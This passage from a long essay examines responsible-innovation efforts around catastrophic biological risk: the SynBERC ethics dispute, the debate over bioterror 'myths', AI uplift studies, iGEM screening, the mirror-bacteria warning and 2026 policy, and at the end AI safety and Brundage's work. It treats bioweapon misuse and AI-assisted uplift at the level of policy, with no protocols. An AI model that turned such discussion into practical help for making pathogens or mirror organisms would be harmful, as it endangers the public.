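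Keasling replied that Rabinow had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, thought the biologists had been waiting for Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow had been waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Costa also said Rabinow never produced a handbook the scientists could understand, or the advice SynBERC's partner companies wanted on communicating with the public in a disaster. Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility. SynBERC maintained that it used the same kinds of DNA and proteins as biologists had since the 1970s, and Keasling considered the idea of a terrorist ordering customised sequences "kind of far-fetched".

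*Bio-fabrication* (Bennett 2011), a doctoral thesis, offers a fuller explanation. In January 2010 Bennett became director of human practices at the BIOFAB, a SynBERC offshoot that made standard genetic parts. Its directors could not say what they wanted from an ethicist, except that the work should be practical. One of them publicly described the job as "keeping the bioengineers from slipping into nerd rapture". Bennett blames the failure on the biologists' greater power and status, and on habits both groups learned in their training.

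The thesis also lends some support to the NSF's complaint. Bennett describes the group's method as observing how the scientists observed the world, paying close attention to their virtues and vices. By his own account, both biologists and social scientists found this trivial and irritating. He also doubted that physical harm should dominate the ethics work. He argued that a danger becomes a risk in the technical sense only when someone can calculate it, and that synthetic biology had no record of disasters on which to base a calculation.

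That is a fair warning against false precision, but nobody needs an exact probability to decide who may order dangerous DNA or what a laboratory should do if a sample goes missing. Rabinow's talk of an attack on the subway is also hard to reconcile with a research programme that had deliberately put its main effort elsewhere. Keasling's team could have tightened security without waiting for a handbook, but Rabinow had received about $723,000 over five years, and it was reasonable to expect him to produce something biologists could use.

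SynBERC then took a more practical approach. In *Building the Future with Biology*, the centre's own history, Bernstein describes a later team under Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, that worked directly with the biologists on planned projects. The team looked for ecological risks before any organism left the laboratory and helped to develop cells that die outside their intended host. Oye had earlier written about weapons in *What rough beast*, where he, Mukunda and Mohr expected synthetic biology to have little effect on security in the near term and to give attackers a modest advantage later. But most of Bernstein's examples concern the release of engineered organisms into the environment, so the dispute seems to have improved work on safety but done less about the misuse that Rabinow feared.

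### The "myths" of easy bioweapons

In their review of Rabinow and Bennett's book *Designing Human Practices*, Balmer and Bulpin place SynBERC among several projects in different countries that tried to bring social scientists and biologists together. One was the Centre for Synthetic Biology and Innovation in London. Three of its members, Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Rabinow. They thought people were worrying too much about bioterrorists, and about the wrong things.

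Their 2014 article, "Synthetic biology and biosecurity: challenging the 'myths'", disputes five common claims:

| Claim | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Synthetic biology makes biology easy enough for terrorists with little training | Standard parts still behave unpredictably, and laboratory work still takes skill |
| Amateur biologists could give terrorists knowledge and equipment | Most amateurs do simple experiments, and the more ambitious ones rely on trained scientists |
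| Cheap DNA lets anyone obtain a dangerous virus | Ordering DNA is only one step, and turning it into a working virus is difficult |
| Non-experts could design a radically new pathogen | Even experts struggle to predict how a genetic change will affect a disease |
| Terrorists want biological weapons that can kill huge numbers of people | Few groups have tried to make them, and simpler weapons are more reliable |

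The argument depends mainly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can hardly write down. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy, or know which step of a published method usually fails. A novice with the same instructions may make no progress for months. A weapon requires several such skills, so its makers also need an organisation that can recruit specialists, keep them working together and avoid discovery.

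This argument has considerable historical support. The Soviet bioweapons programme had enormous resources, yet it struggled to move production from one plant to another even with written procedures. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons failed.

The three also asked why the simpler story was so popular. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, which draws on their years of attending meetings of synthetic biologists, diplomats and security officials, argues that both the field's promoters and the people who managed its security risks had reasons to ignore how difficult the work was. Promoters could attract money by saying that biology was becoming easy, and the same claim made the threat look more urgent. The claim could also change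 with the audience. SynBERC's stated mission was to make biology easier to engineer, but when a reporter asked about terrorists, its director thought that customised sequences were an unlikely weapon.

### The reply from biosecurity

Biosecurity specialists mostly accept that tacit skill matters, but they doubt that it will remain a strong barrier. Trump, Lentzos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the cost, time and skill needed to use the tools had already fallen, and that users would need less and less knowledge as the methods became more streamlined. They acknowledged that people working alone still faced significant barriers, so the two articles disagree more about how early to prepare than about the present.

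The myths article was about terrorists who lack expertise, so its argument provides little reassurance about experts who become terrorists. The US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist in a government biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001 on his own.

A high rate of failure is also less reassuring when a single success could start a pandemic. Suppose that 50 groups make a serious attempt over a decade, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of failing because it lacks the necessary tacit skill. The chance that at least one succeeds would still be about 5 per cent. The real numbers could be far lower, and Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris had good reason to think that few groups would try. But knowing that most terrorists would fail is not enough to decide how much to spend on preventing a rare success.

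AI may weaken the tacit-skill premise more directly, because a novice can describe a failed experiment to a chatbot and ask what went wrong, as a student would ask an experienced colleague. In 2025 the research organisation SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory problems. The best AI model scored about twice as high as expert virologists did on questions in their own specialities. Some knowledge that scientists used to gain only through laboratory work is therefore now available in writing.

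Knowing the answer is still different from being able to do the work. In the summer of 2025 another research group, Active Site, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in building a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI assistance completed the core sequence, compared with 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, not a meaningful difference. The trial is the best direct test of the tacit-skill argument so far, and its result is consistent with that argument. But the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the models available by late 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial, so it would be risky to base policy on the assumption that the next test will give the same result. AI also helps less with the other half of the problem, organising a secret project and keeping it going.

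### What scientists say when asked about risk

By the mid-2010s, British funders expected synthetic biologists to practise responsible innovation, and two groups of social scientists studied what this meant to the biologists.

*Reflections on the practice of Responsible (Research and) Innovation in synthetic biology* (2020) draws on interviews with 19 senior scientists. Most associated RRI with avoiding risk and obeying regulations, and thought it would matter more once a project came close to a product. They considered their own work safe because they used harmless strains that would not survive outside the laboratory. The interviewers took this as a sign that the scientists were confusing RRI with ELSI, since RRI is also supposed to cover the purposes of research. But one microbiologist said that the responsible thing was "not creating the super-pathogen", which is a very good starting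 point for addressing catastrophic risk. The weakness in the scientists' view was their confidence that existing regulation had already dealt with the danger.

McLeod, de Saille and Nerlich (2018), in *Risk in synthetic biology*, describe workshops at one of six new British research centres. They asked six groups of 10 to 12 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians to build a Lego model of the biggest risk in their work, without defining "risk". A few modelled an accidental release. Most chose stress, loneliness, a failed career or commercial pressure on science, and they saw biosecurity as something individuals or groups could manage.

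McLeod and colleagues reasonably conclude that RRI should pay more attention to researchers' welfare. Their results also show that when a funder asks scientists an open question about risk, very few may mention a danger that is remote from their daily work, even if it is the worst one.

Ethicists treated misuse as a minor topic. In *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics*, Kurtoğlu, Yıldız and Arda (2024) reviewed 58 theoretical papers from 2005 to 2020 and sorted them into five themes. Three concern the moral status of synthetic organisms, the meaning of life, and metaphors such as "playing God". Dual use comes under a fourth, on knowledge, and biosecurity and bioterrorism are two items in a long list under the fifth, on risk and caution.

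### Students who must consider both

The most successful attempt to combine the two approaches may be iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition. Student teams spend a summer building microorganisms with useful new properties, then present them at a large gathering in the autumn. All teams also do "human practices" work, which requires them to look beyond the laboratory.

Social scientists have used the iGEM competition to try out their own methods. *Left to their own devices* describes how two of them worked with the University of Sheffield's 2010 team and adapted Rabinow and Bennett's ideas. *Constructing future scenarios as a tool to foster responsible research and innovation* reports a similar collaboration between iGEM teams and SYNENERGENE, a European RRI project that ran from 2013 to 2017.

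iGEM also checks for danger. Trump and colleagues report that organisers and judges review each team's materials and planned experiments, a safety and security committee gives them further scrutiny, and a commercial partner screens for hazards. The FBI has sponsored the competition and worked with it to raise awareness of misuse. Some of the same people handle both subjects. SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* profiles Tessa Alexanian, a former competitor who joined the safety and security committee and also became an executive member of the human practices committee.

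This arrangement has some advantages over SynBERC's. Students choose a new project every year, so a reviewer can object before anyone has built a career on it. They also want to compete and win prizes, which gives the organisers an influence over them that Rabinow never had over Keasling's laboratories. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* credits iGEM with teaching thousands of young scientists about security. It is much harder to show that this teaching has prevented any misuse, and somebody planning an attack would have no reason to enter the competition.

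### The Human Brain Project's opinion on dual use

The Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, combined the approaches in neuroscience. Its own RRI researchers helped to produce an opinion on "responsible dual use" in 2018.

The EU funded only civilian research, but the opinion argued that the line between civilian and military work was too simple. A civilian study of the brain might later help an army control weapons or police interrogate suspects. The opinion therefore proposed considering political, security, intelligence and military uses together, and making scientists and institutions responsible for thinking about them during the research.

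The opinion is good evidence that RRI can deal with deliberate misuse, but weaker evidence that it can deal with catastrophe, because it mainly covered surveillance, manipulation and new weapons in the hands of governments. These could do great harm, but few could plausibly kill a large part of humanity.

### Japan's synthetic biologists

Japan has put large sums into making fuels, chemicals and medicines with engineered organisms, including about one trillion yen for national projects in the 2022 fiscal year. Matsuo, Hagino and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation*, ask what the country's synthetic biologists should do about the social side of this work. They analysed policies, research programmes and existing initiatives but did not survey the biologists, so their article offers more evidence about institutions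 than about individual scientists' beliefs.

They found many separate efforts but no settled practice. Some Japanese programmes ask applicants to plan for ELSI from the beginning, and researchers in molecular robotics have agreed on ethical principles. But people understand ELSI differently across fields. Some take it to mean research misconduct, others medical ethics or whether consumers will accept a new food. Scientists also tend to leave rules to the government, whose officials change posts too often to build much technical expertise.

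Matsuo and colleagues recommend that researchers become more active in three areas: following technical and social trends, considering safety and security, and helping to set technical standards. They thus treat security as part of ELSI and RRI, and as important as the other two areas. They note that Japan has usually handled security in separate policy areas, although the Science Council of Japan added dual use to its code of conduct in 2013.

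Matsuo and colleagues worry mainly that existing checks rely on comparison with what is already known. Regulators assess a modified organism by comparing it with a conventional one, which may be impossible if it has no natural counterpart. Lists of dangerous pathogens have a similar weakness. They judge that AI cannot yet easily produce an entirely new pathogen, but that it could help someone alter a known one so that DNA suppliers fail to recognise it. AI could also improve safety assessments.

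Matsuo and colleagues want researchers to build safeguards into their designs, develop better biological containment and raise the alarm about dangerous work, as scientists did over mirror life. The wider research community would then discuss with outsiders the conditions under which the work could continue. This would give security a regular place in RRI. But Matsuo and colleagues do not say how large a danger would justify stopping a project, and they leave the benefits and risks of gain-of-function research for further discussion. They also admit that voluntary action is hard to enforce and that safety and security rules need government backing. Because Japanese universities have no established way to reward scientists for this kind of work, Matsuo and colleagues suggest conference prizes, with iGEM as a model, or making such work a condition of publication.

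## Mirror bacteria

In 2019 the NSF, which had insisted on ethics work at SynBERC, funded the first steps towards building a mirror image of a natural cell. The plan included ethics from the start. In December 2024 some of the project's scientists joined a public warning that nobody should create mirror organisms because they might kill people, animals and plants worldwide, but the warning did not come from the project's ethics work.

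### What a mirror bacterium might do

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but their shapes differ, so one may fit an enzyme that the other does not. Life relies almost entirely on one form of each molecule. For example, proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars.

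Chemists can already make mirror-image forms of many biological molecules, which are useful because the body is slow to break them down. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by co-hosts of a 2026 conference in Singapore, gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be a complete organism made from mirror-image molecules and, unlike a drug, could reproduce. Nobody has yet created one.

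The same property that makes the molecules useful would make mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems rely heavily on molecular shape to recognise invaders, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would probably have little effect on it. Outside the body, the viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species. That would be a global catastrophe, and might be an existential one.

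All of this is uncertain. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, and it might starve. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the technical report behind the 2024 warning uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but they could not confirm all of it without creating the organism, which makes this an extreme case of the Collingridge dilemma.

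### The 2019 award

The money came from an NSF programme on synthetic cells. As with SPICE, the projects came out of a five-day workshop. The National Academies' *Reflections on the National Science Foundation's Understanding the Rules of Life Program* (2023) quotes the NSF's instruction that each team should include at least one bioethics researcher. Teams also had to plan how to educate students and the public.

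Neal Devaraj, a chemist at the University of California, San Diego, and Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, led the mirror-cell team. Dillon's university news article, *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, puts the award at $4 million over four years. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $2,814,014 for San Diego, which may be only that university's share.

According to the project's abstract, the researchers wanted to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". They planned five linked activities, three of them scientific. The fourth was to identify gaps in the ethical, legal and environmental framework for synthetic cells and propose new ways of measuring the risks and rewards of mirror life. The fifth was a museum exhibition, "The Mirror World", which would use art to explain chirality.

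John Evans, a sociologist who co-directs San Diego's Institute for Practical Ethics, was to lead a bioethics advisory panel. Isaacs said the ethical work would examine whether the project led to "new societal or environmental concerns". On paper, this arrangement was better than those of the genome programme or SPICE, because the ethicists would start at the same time as the scientists and their subject explicitly included risk.

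In March 2023 the National Academies held a workshop to review the projects the NSF programme had funded. Isaacs described a long-term vision of a mirror system that could "coexist almost orthogonally from the natural living world", meaning that the two would hardly interact. In the 2024 warning, the main danger was much the same independence, because natural life might have no way to control a mirror organism.

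The workshop's discussion of social questions was mostly about explaining the research to the public. Participants also talked about unintended consequences in general. One suggested a "kill switch" for cells that repair themselves, and another recalled that nobody had foreseen what chlorofluorocarbons would do to the ozone layer. Jef Boeke, who led a different project, wanted bioethicists to challenge the scientists, for instance about who would benefit from a technology. The session covered several projects, so it would be unfair to expect a full risk assessment. But the published account does not record anyone asking whether a mirror cell could infect people, even though this was the project whose cells natural life might be unable to attack.

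### What the project's ethicists discussed

Evans, Callender, Devaraj, Isaacs and Kaebnick (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, describe a group they had formed about five years earlier to discuss the ethics of mirror molecules. The five, including philosopher of science Craig Callender and bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick, met about once a quarter to discuss the work in Devaraj's and Isaacs's laboratories and where the technology might lead. They say they had not specifically considered whether anyone should make mirror bacteria.

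Their article does not mention the NSF award. But Devaraj and Isaacs led the funded project, Evans was to lead its ethics panel, and the discussion group began meeting about a year after the grant started. The group was therefore probably that panel, or grew out of it.

Surprisingly, the group did not consider mirror bacteria, even though the project's stated aim was a mirror cell. One reason may be that the cell was still many years away. Isaacs told the 2023 workshop that even some of the intermediate steps would take years, so the group spent its time on the molecules that the laboratories were already making. Nordmann might have approved of this focus, but a mirror cell met his own test for a scenario worth examining, because it was the declared goal of a funded project.

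Another reason was that the team lacked the relevant expertise. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a set of replies in *Issues in Science and Technology* to Evans and the others, includes one from Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who worked on the project. She writes that she had concentrated on one part of the problem and was not equipped to consider the effects on ecology or human health, and that "there was no mechanism in place to caution us" about dangers in fields the team did not know.

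Adamala is right that the team needed specialists to assess the danger, but it did not need them to ask what would happen if the organism escaped. The team could have asked that at its first meeting and then looked for an immunologist to answer it. The grant included a promise to measure the risks of mirror life, which was a good reason to do so.

### How the alarm arose

Adamala took part in early conversations about the danger because she also worked on the safety of other new technologies. She changed her mind after others presented the medical and environmental evidence. In 2024 Devaraj and Isaacs were invited to join a consortium of dozens of synthetic biologists and research leaders who were preparing a statement. Neither Adamala nor Evans and the others say who first raised the concern or who called the consortium together.

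The consortium brought in experts in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, three of the fields the discussion group lacked. In December 2024, more than 30 scientists from ten countries published their warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies co-wrote the report. Several signatories had previously seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, and their warning is easier to believe because it goes against their own research plans.

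They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms without "compelling evidence for reassurance" about the danger. They also urged funders not to support attempts to create them, and called for further scrutiny of technologies that might make creating them possible. Manchester News quotes one of the scientists as saying they did not recommend restricting research on mirror molecules, or work on synthetic cells that does not lead directly to mirror bacteria.

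This was a much stronger recommendation than the one at Asilomar, where biologists had paused their experiments to work out how to resume them. It was also easier to make. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them. Nobody has created mirror bacteria, and by most accounts they would have few benefits that mirror molecules could not provide. Attempts to stop a more useful technology would probably meet much more resistance.

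Some defenders of risky virus research have accepted the argument about mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, discusses a 2026 article in which Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall apply three questions they had developed for gain-of-function work: whether the research addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether its risks can be minimised. They conclude that creating mirror organisms fails this test, and that even a remote chance of an escape matters if it could be existential. Wain-Hobson agrees but complains that the two have not been equally strict about dangerous viruses. The complaint is reasonable, although a virus that might kill millions is still a smaller danger than an organism that might threaten most species.

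After the *Science* article, its authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. A speaker at a 2025 workshop, evidently from the fund, called it a small non-profit supported by "5 or 6 science philanthropies". The fund came after the technical assessment, so this shows who has paid for much of the later debate, but not who paid for the original work. ORF Middle East lists events hosted by the University of Manchester, the US National Academies, the Institut Pasteur (with the fund), the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the UK Government Office for Science.

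### Where research should stop

The *Science* article did not specify which steps towards mirror bacteria scientists could still take. Evans and colleagues agree that nobody should make the bacteria, but they worry that some scientists might read the warning as allowing work to continue until making one is almost trivial. Others might give up any work that could one day contribute to making one, which would be absurd because, as Evans and colleagues write, "All biochemistry produces precursor knowledge."

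They propose a series of barriers instead. They imagine research as a slippery slope, with ordinary biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. Scientists may work freely above the current barrier. When they reach it, they stop while experts and the public consider whether to keep it or move it further down. Governments could enforce a barrier by law, but institutional rules and the fear of becoming known as a rogue scientist might often be enough.

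A good barrier has to be clear and mark a difference that people care about. Their model is the line between gene edits that affect only the patient and edits that the patient's descendants would inherit, which has held for about 50 years. Their example of a bad barrier is a rule that would allow inherited changes only for "serious" diseases. Everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but people disagree about deafness, so researchers could gradually extend the word to cover more conditions.

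Evans and the others offer five candidates for a forbidden step in mirror-life research, without insisting on any of them. The earliest concern parts of a cell, and the later ones concern whole cells and their ability to reproduce. They are wary of the later barriers because companies and researchers who had come that far would have invested too much to stop easily. They suggest that making one of the cell parts could be the forbidden step for now. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists regard the same part as a red line.

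At each barrier, the public could question the purpose of the whole line of research, which the SPICE panel could not do. Evans and the others think public values should guide policy in general terms and experts should turn those values into specific rules.

The main criticism is that the proposal assumes people will follow the rules. A physical scientist at the RAND Corporation wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that it did not take enough account of people who want to cause a catastrophe. The scientist argued that such people cannot do the long and expensive basic research themselves, so the best way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". On this view, legitimate scientists should stop well before the dangerous point and leave a gap, or firebreak, too wide for a malicious group to cross. The scientist accepted that this could mean giving up some useful discoveries.

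The two proposals are compatible if the first barrier is high enough up the slope. But the barriers may not work as a lasting firebreak, because they are designed to move. If a committee reviews a barrier every five years, and each review has a one in ten chance of wrongly moving it down, the chance of at least one wrong move in 50 years is about 65 per cent. Moving the barrier back would not help much, because the research done in the meantime would already be public. Reviewers should therefore need much stronger evidence to move a barrier down than to keep it in place.

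### The scientists who disagree

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made some of the most advanced mirror molecules, responded in a 2025 *Nature* article on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. Zhu stressed how many questions remained unanswered and called for "rational and informed debate" based on careful attention to what scientists had learned. A strict red line could prohibit Zhu's own work, so Zhu has an interest in the outcome, but Zhu also knows unusually well how difficult the remaining steps are.

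*Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes two symposia that Japanese scientists held on the subject. At the first, during a meeting of the Japanese Society for Cell Synthesis Research in Tokyo, the organisers asked whether regulation was necessary at all. James Smith, deputy director of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, argued for preventing mirror life in a recorded message. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed one of the field's main tools, replied in a second recorded message that science depends on unpredictable discoveries, and that the research should continue if containment can guarantee safety.

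Most of those present agreed with Shimizu. In the discussion and an online survey, the majority saw no problem with creating fragile, easily controlled mirror cells, provided that laboratories strictly contained them. Most researchers also resisted red lines that might cover their own work. Some feared a repeat of the rules on genetic modification, which they thought had been hard to relax once in place.

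Several speakers doubted that the danger was as great as the warning suggested. One leading scientist said that creating mirror life might take more than 100 years. A theoretical physicist guessed that a single escaped organism would have almost no chance of surviving. At the second symposium, held by the Biophysical Society of Japan, the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa pointed out that mirror bacteria could not exchange genes with natural ones. They would therefore adapt slowly, and a strain that could not make some essential nutrient would probably die out before evolving the ability to make it.

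These arguments are serious but apply mainly to weak organisms and small escapes. An accident would probably release many bacteria. If each had an independent one in a million chance of starting a lasting population, a spill of ten million would almost certainly start one. The chances would not be independent, since a lack of food could kill them all, so the physicist may still be right. Furusawa's argument is stronger, but someone might later make a fragile cell more robust. Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist who thought fragile mirror cells should be allowed, acknowledged that risk.

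Kiga has also led discussions of ELSI and RRI in the field. The other two speakers with a background in the social side of science were more concerned with how to reach a decision. Koichi Mikami, a social scientist, said the international meetings had involved hundreds of people but not a wide enough range. He thought scientists should not lead the discussion alone, and that it was irresponsible to call for regulation without considering how to make it work. Makiko Matsuo, a specialist in policy, ELSI and RRI, told the second symposium that anyone who wanted to create mirror life would first have to show that it was safe.

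Mikami advised seeking an open dialogue before rushing into countermeasures. This is sensible while mirror bacteria remain at least a decade away, but it becomes risky if the discussion takes longer than the research. Matsuo's position is safer because the organism would not be created if people failed to agree. The two positions work well together, since the public debate need not be rushed if nobody may create the organism until the debate is finished.

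Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that the audience's make-up may explain the result. They also think the starting question mattered. The Japanese meetings began by asking whether regulation was needed or how probable a crisis was, while the fund grew out of a technical assessment of the risks. Both points are plausible, and they apply equally to the 2024 consortium, whose members came together to prepare a statement.

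### An undecided audience in Washington

On 3 October 2025, Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, held a workshop in Washington for people who might have to implement any rules. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, report that more than 125 people attended, about two thirds of them online. Attendees included biosafety officers, life scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff. An NIH grant and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supported the event.

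The organisers polled the participants on three questions:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How risky would it be to create mirror life? | Extremely 16%, very 18%, moderately 27%, slightly 3%, not at all 0%, don't know 36% |
| Should research aimed explicitly at creating mirror organisms be prohibited at this stage? | Yes 27%, no 31%, unsure 42% |
| Should governments already be considering regulation? | Yes 80%, no 6%, unsure 14% |

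Gillum and colleagues nevertheless report a consensus that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. This is hard to reconcile with the second poll, in which more people opposed a prohibition than supported it. Some may have changed their minds during the day, or opposed a legal ban but still thought scientists should hold back. The polls also suggest that the fund has not simply paid for agreement, since it supported a meeting at which barely a quarter backed the central demand of the 2024 warning.

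Participants found it easier to agree on the research in between. They wanted work on mirror molecules to continue under existing safety rules, and proposed "evidence gates" for steps that might make replication possible. At each gate, a scientific milestone would trigger a new review of the risks and benefits. These gates are similar to the barriers of Evans and colleagues, and they raise the same question of who would have the power to say no.

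Workshop participants also discussed Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents had demanded a say over recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. The city passed strict rules, and the biotechnology company Biogen later chose it for a pilot plant because the rules were clear and consistent, so public control need not drive research away. But a city's rules cover only its own laboratories, and a mirror bacterium made elsewhere could still reach its residents. Participants therefore wanted both local and international rules, and recognised that the institutions needed for international rules did not yet exist.

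### What governments and advisers did in 2026

Official bodies began to take clearer positions in 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief on 9 March. According to United Nations University, the brief judges the risks of mirror molecules to be low but those of self-replicating mirror life to be "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. In October the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism published *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, which warns of possibly irreversible harm to people and ecosystems.

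| Body | What it wants or requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | International safeguards, including red lines, well before mirror life becomes possible | Nobody |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| Ethics Advice Mechanism | Discussion of stopping points now, with prevention preferred to countermeasures | Nobody |
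| UKRI | Applicants must consider and justify the misuse risks of work such as mirror life | Researchers it funds |
| U.S. government | No federal money for creating mirror organisms | Federal agencies and the researchers and institutions they fund |

The ethics committees have thus taken up a catastrophic risk, a change from the documents that founded ELSI and RRI. Abdurakhmonov (2026), in *Human-capital architecture for biosafety and responsible synthetic biology*, writes that the UNESCO committee's report on synthetic biology names red lines and calls for involving affected publics as well as experts. Such a report cannot stop an experiment, and Abdurakhmonov points out that it also cannot ensure that consultation is sincere or that scientists treat an ethical limit as part of the design of their work.

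The American ban can do so, but the text on mirror life is very short. A footnote to the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research says that enhancing the harmful consequences of a biological agent "includes creation of mirror organisms". The policy does not say which earlier steps, if any, are banned, and it allows most purely computational research. As with other dangerous work, it cuts off only federal money. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror organism made as a weapon, but not one made out of curiosity.

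Tucholski (2026) argues that synthetic cells expose weaknesses in older rules based on particular organisms or DNA sequences, because some of these cells fall between the usual categories. Reviewers would do better to look at what a cell can do, such as whether it can reproduce.

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for prevention. It argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might be impossible after that. It gives little weight to policies that adapt as the technology develops, since there may be few reliable warning signs. This directly challenges the barriers and evidence gates, although a gate that required strong proof of safety would answer much of the objection.

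RAND runs this work from its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, but the strategy is unlike most security policy. Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy impossible because the materials and skills are available worldwide. They also consider it dangerous because it could make rival states suspect each other of building a weapon. They want the United States to share its risk assessments with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. The United States would give up little by making that promise, since a mirror bacterium would probably be as dangerous to its owner as to an enemy. They also want to limit work on countermeasures, whereas Kiga had suggested stockpiling mirror drugs for the worst case.

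RAND also wants governments to explain the subject to the public. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, recommend plain language, openness and careful use of analogies. They write that governments "have not yet articulated policy responses", which was slightly out of date because the American funding ban had appeared eleven days earlier. It is still broadly true that few non-specialists have heard of mirror life. RAND followed this in November with *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which it funded itself.

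The experts who met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026 did not settle where the red line should be either. The co-hosts from the National University of Singapore report in The Straits Times that scientists have no consensus on how early in the work towards mirror bacteria to draw it, because the same technologies also produce useful medicines. The co-hosts favour closer scrutiny as research begins to combine the abilities needed to make the bacteria, and suggest that countries can act through their own research funders without waiting for a treaty.

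They also warn that there may be less time than scientists thought in 2024. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, a synthetic cell assembled from non-living components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, and the co-hosts do not consider it alive. But it belongs to the kind of research that the 2024 authors wanted to leave unrestricted, and it has made assembling a whole cell look more achievable. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. The UN's advisers have recommended a global forum to agree on safeguards, but for now no international body has the authority to stop anyone from trying to make one.

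## Artificial intelligence: ethics and safety as separate fields

Two research fields study what could go wrong with artificial intelligence, and both developed largely outside responsible innovation. AI ethics deals mostly with harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair automated decisions. AI safety deals with systems that malfunction, are misused or escape human control, and part of it is explicitly about the end of humanity. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) calls that part "AI existential safety" and defines it as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance.

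### Brundage's case for responsible innovation in AI

Miles Brundage, whom Beckstead interviewed in 2014 about responsible innovation and catastrophic risk, was one of the few people who worked on both subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation*, Brundage (2016) complained that research on AI's social effects usually examined one application at a time and gave little guidance to anyone working on another. He wanted AI researchers to adopt three habits from responsible innovation: considering how their design choices might affect society, thinking about which applications to pursue and how much theoretical work to do, and asking members of the public what they wanted from AI and needed to know about it.

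None of the three habits refers to catastrophe, but Brundage took the subject seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that making very capable AI systems act in line with human values would be both difficult and vital. In a 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage called the book a "seminal contribution" to several fields, including the analysis of catastrophic risk.

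In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) judged the governance of AI against the four dimensions of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's framework. He found too little anticipation and reflexivity, a narrow idea of inclusion (mostly the gender and racial diversity of AI researchers), and hardly any responsiveness.

Brundage's complaint about anticipation was almost the opposite of the one that Nathan and Hyams later made about RRI. He thought that studies of AI's future concentrated on technical trends and "extreme outcomes" and neglected the more complicated indirect effects of automation. In his view, people already discussed catastrophe, but without any shared method. Energy researchers had standard scenarios, decades of data and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to compare experts' views, whereas each new study of AI's future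 tended to start from scratch.

He also reported that some sceptics thought the danger of losing control of AI was too distant to matter or impossible to study usefully yet, and that others thought it distracted people from more pressing problems. Nordmann had made similar objections to speculation about nanotechnology. The sceptics' objections about AI were stronger in 2019 than they are now, because AI has advanced so quickly since then.

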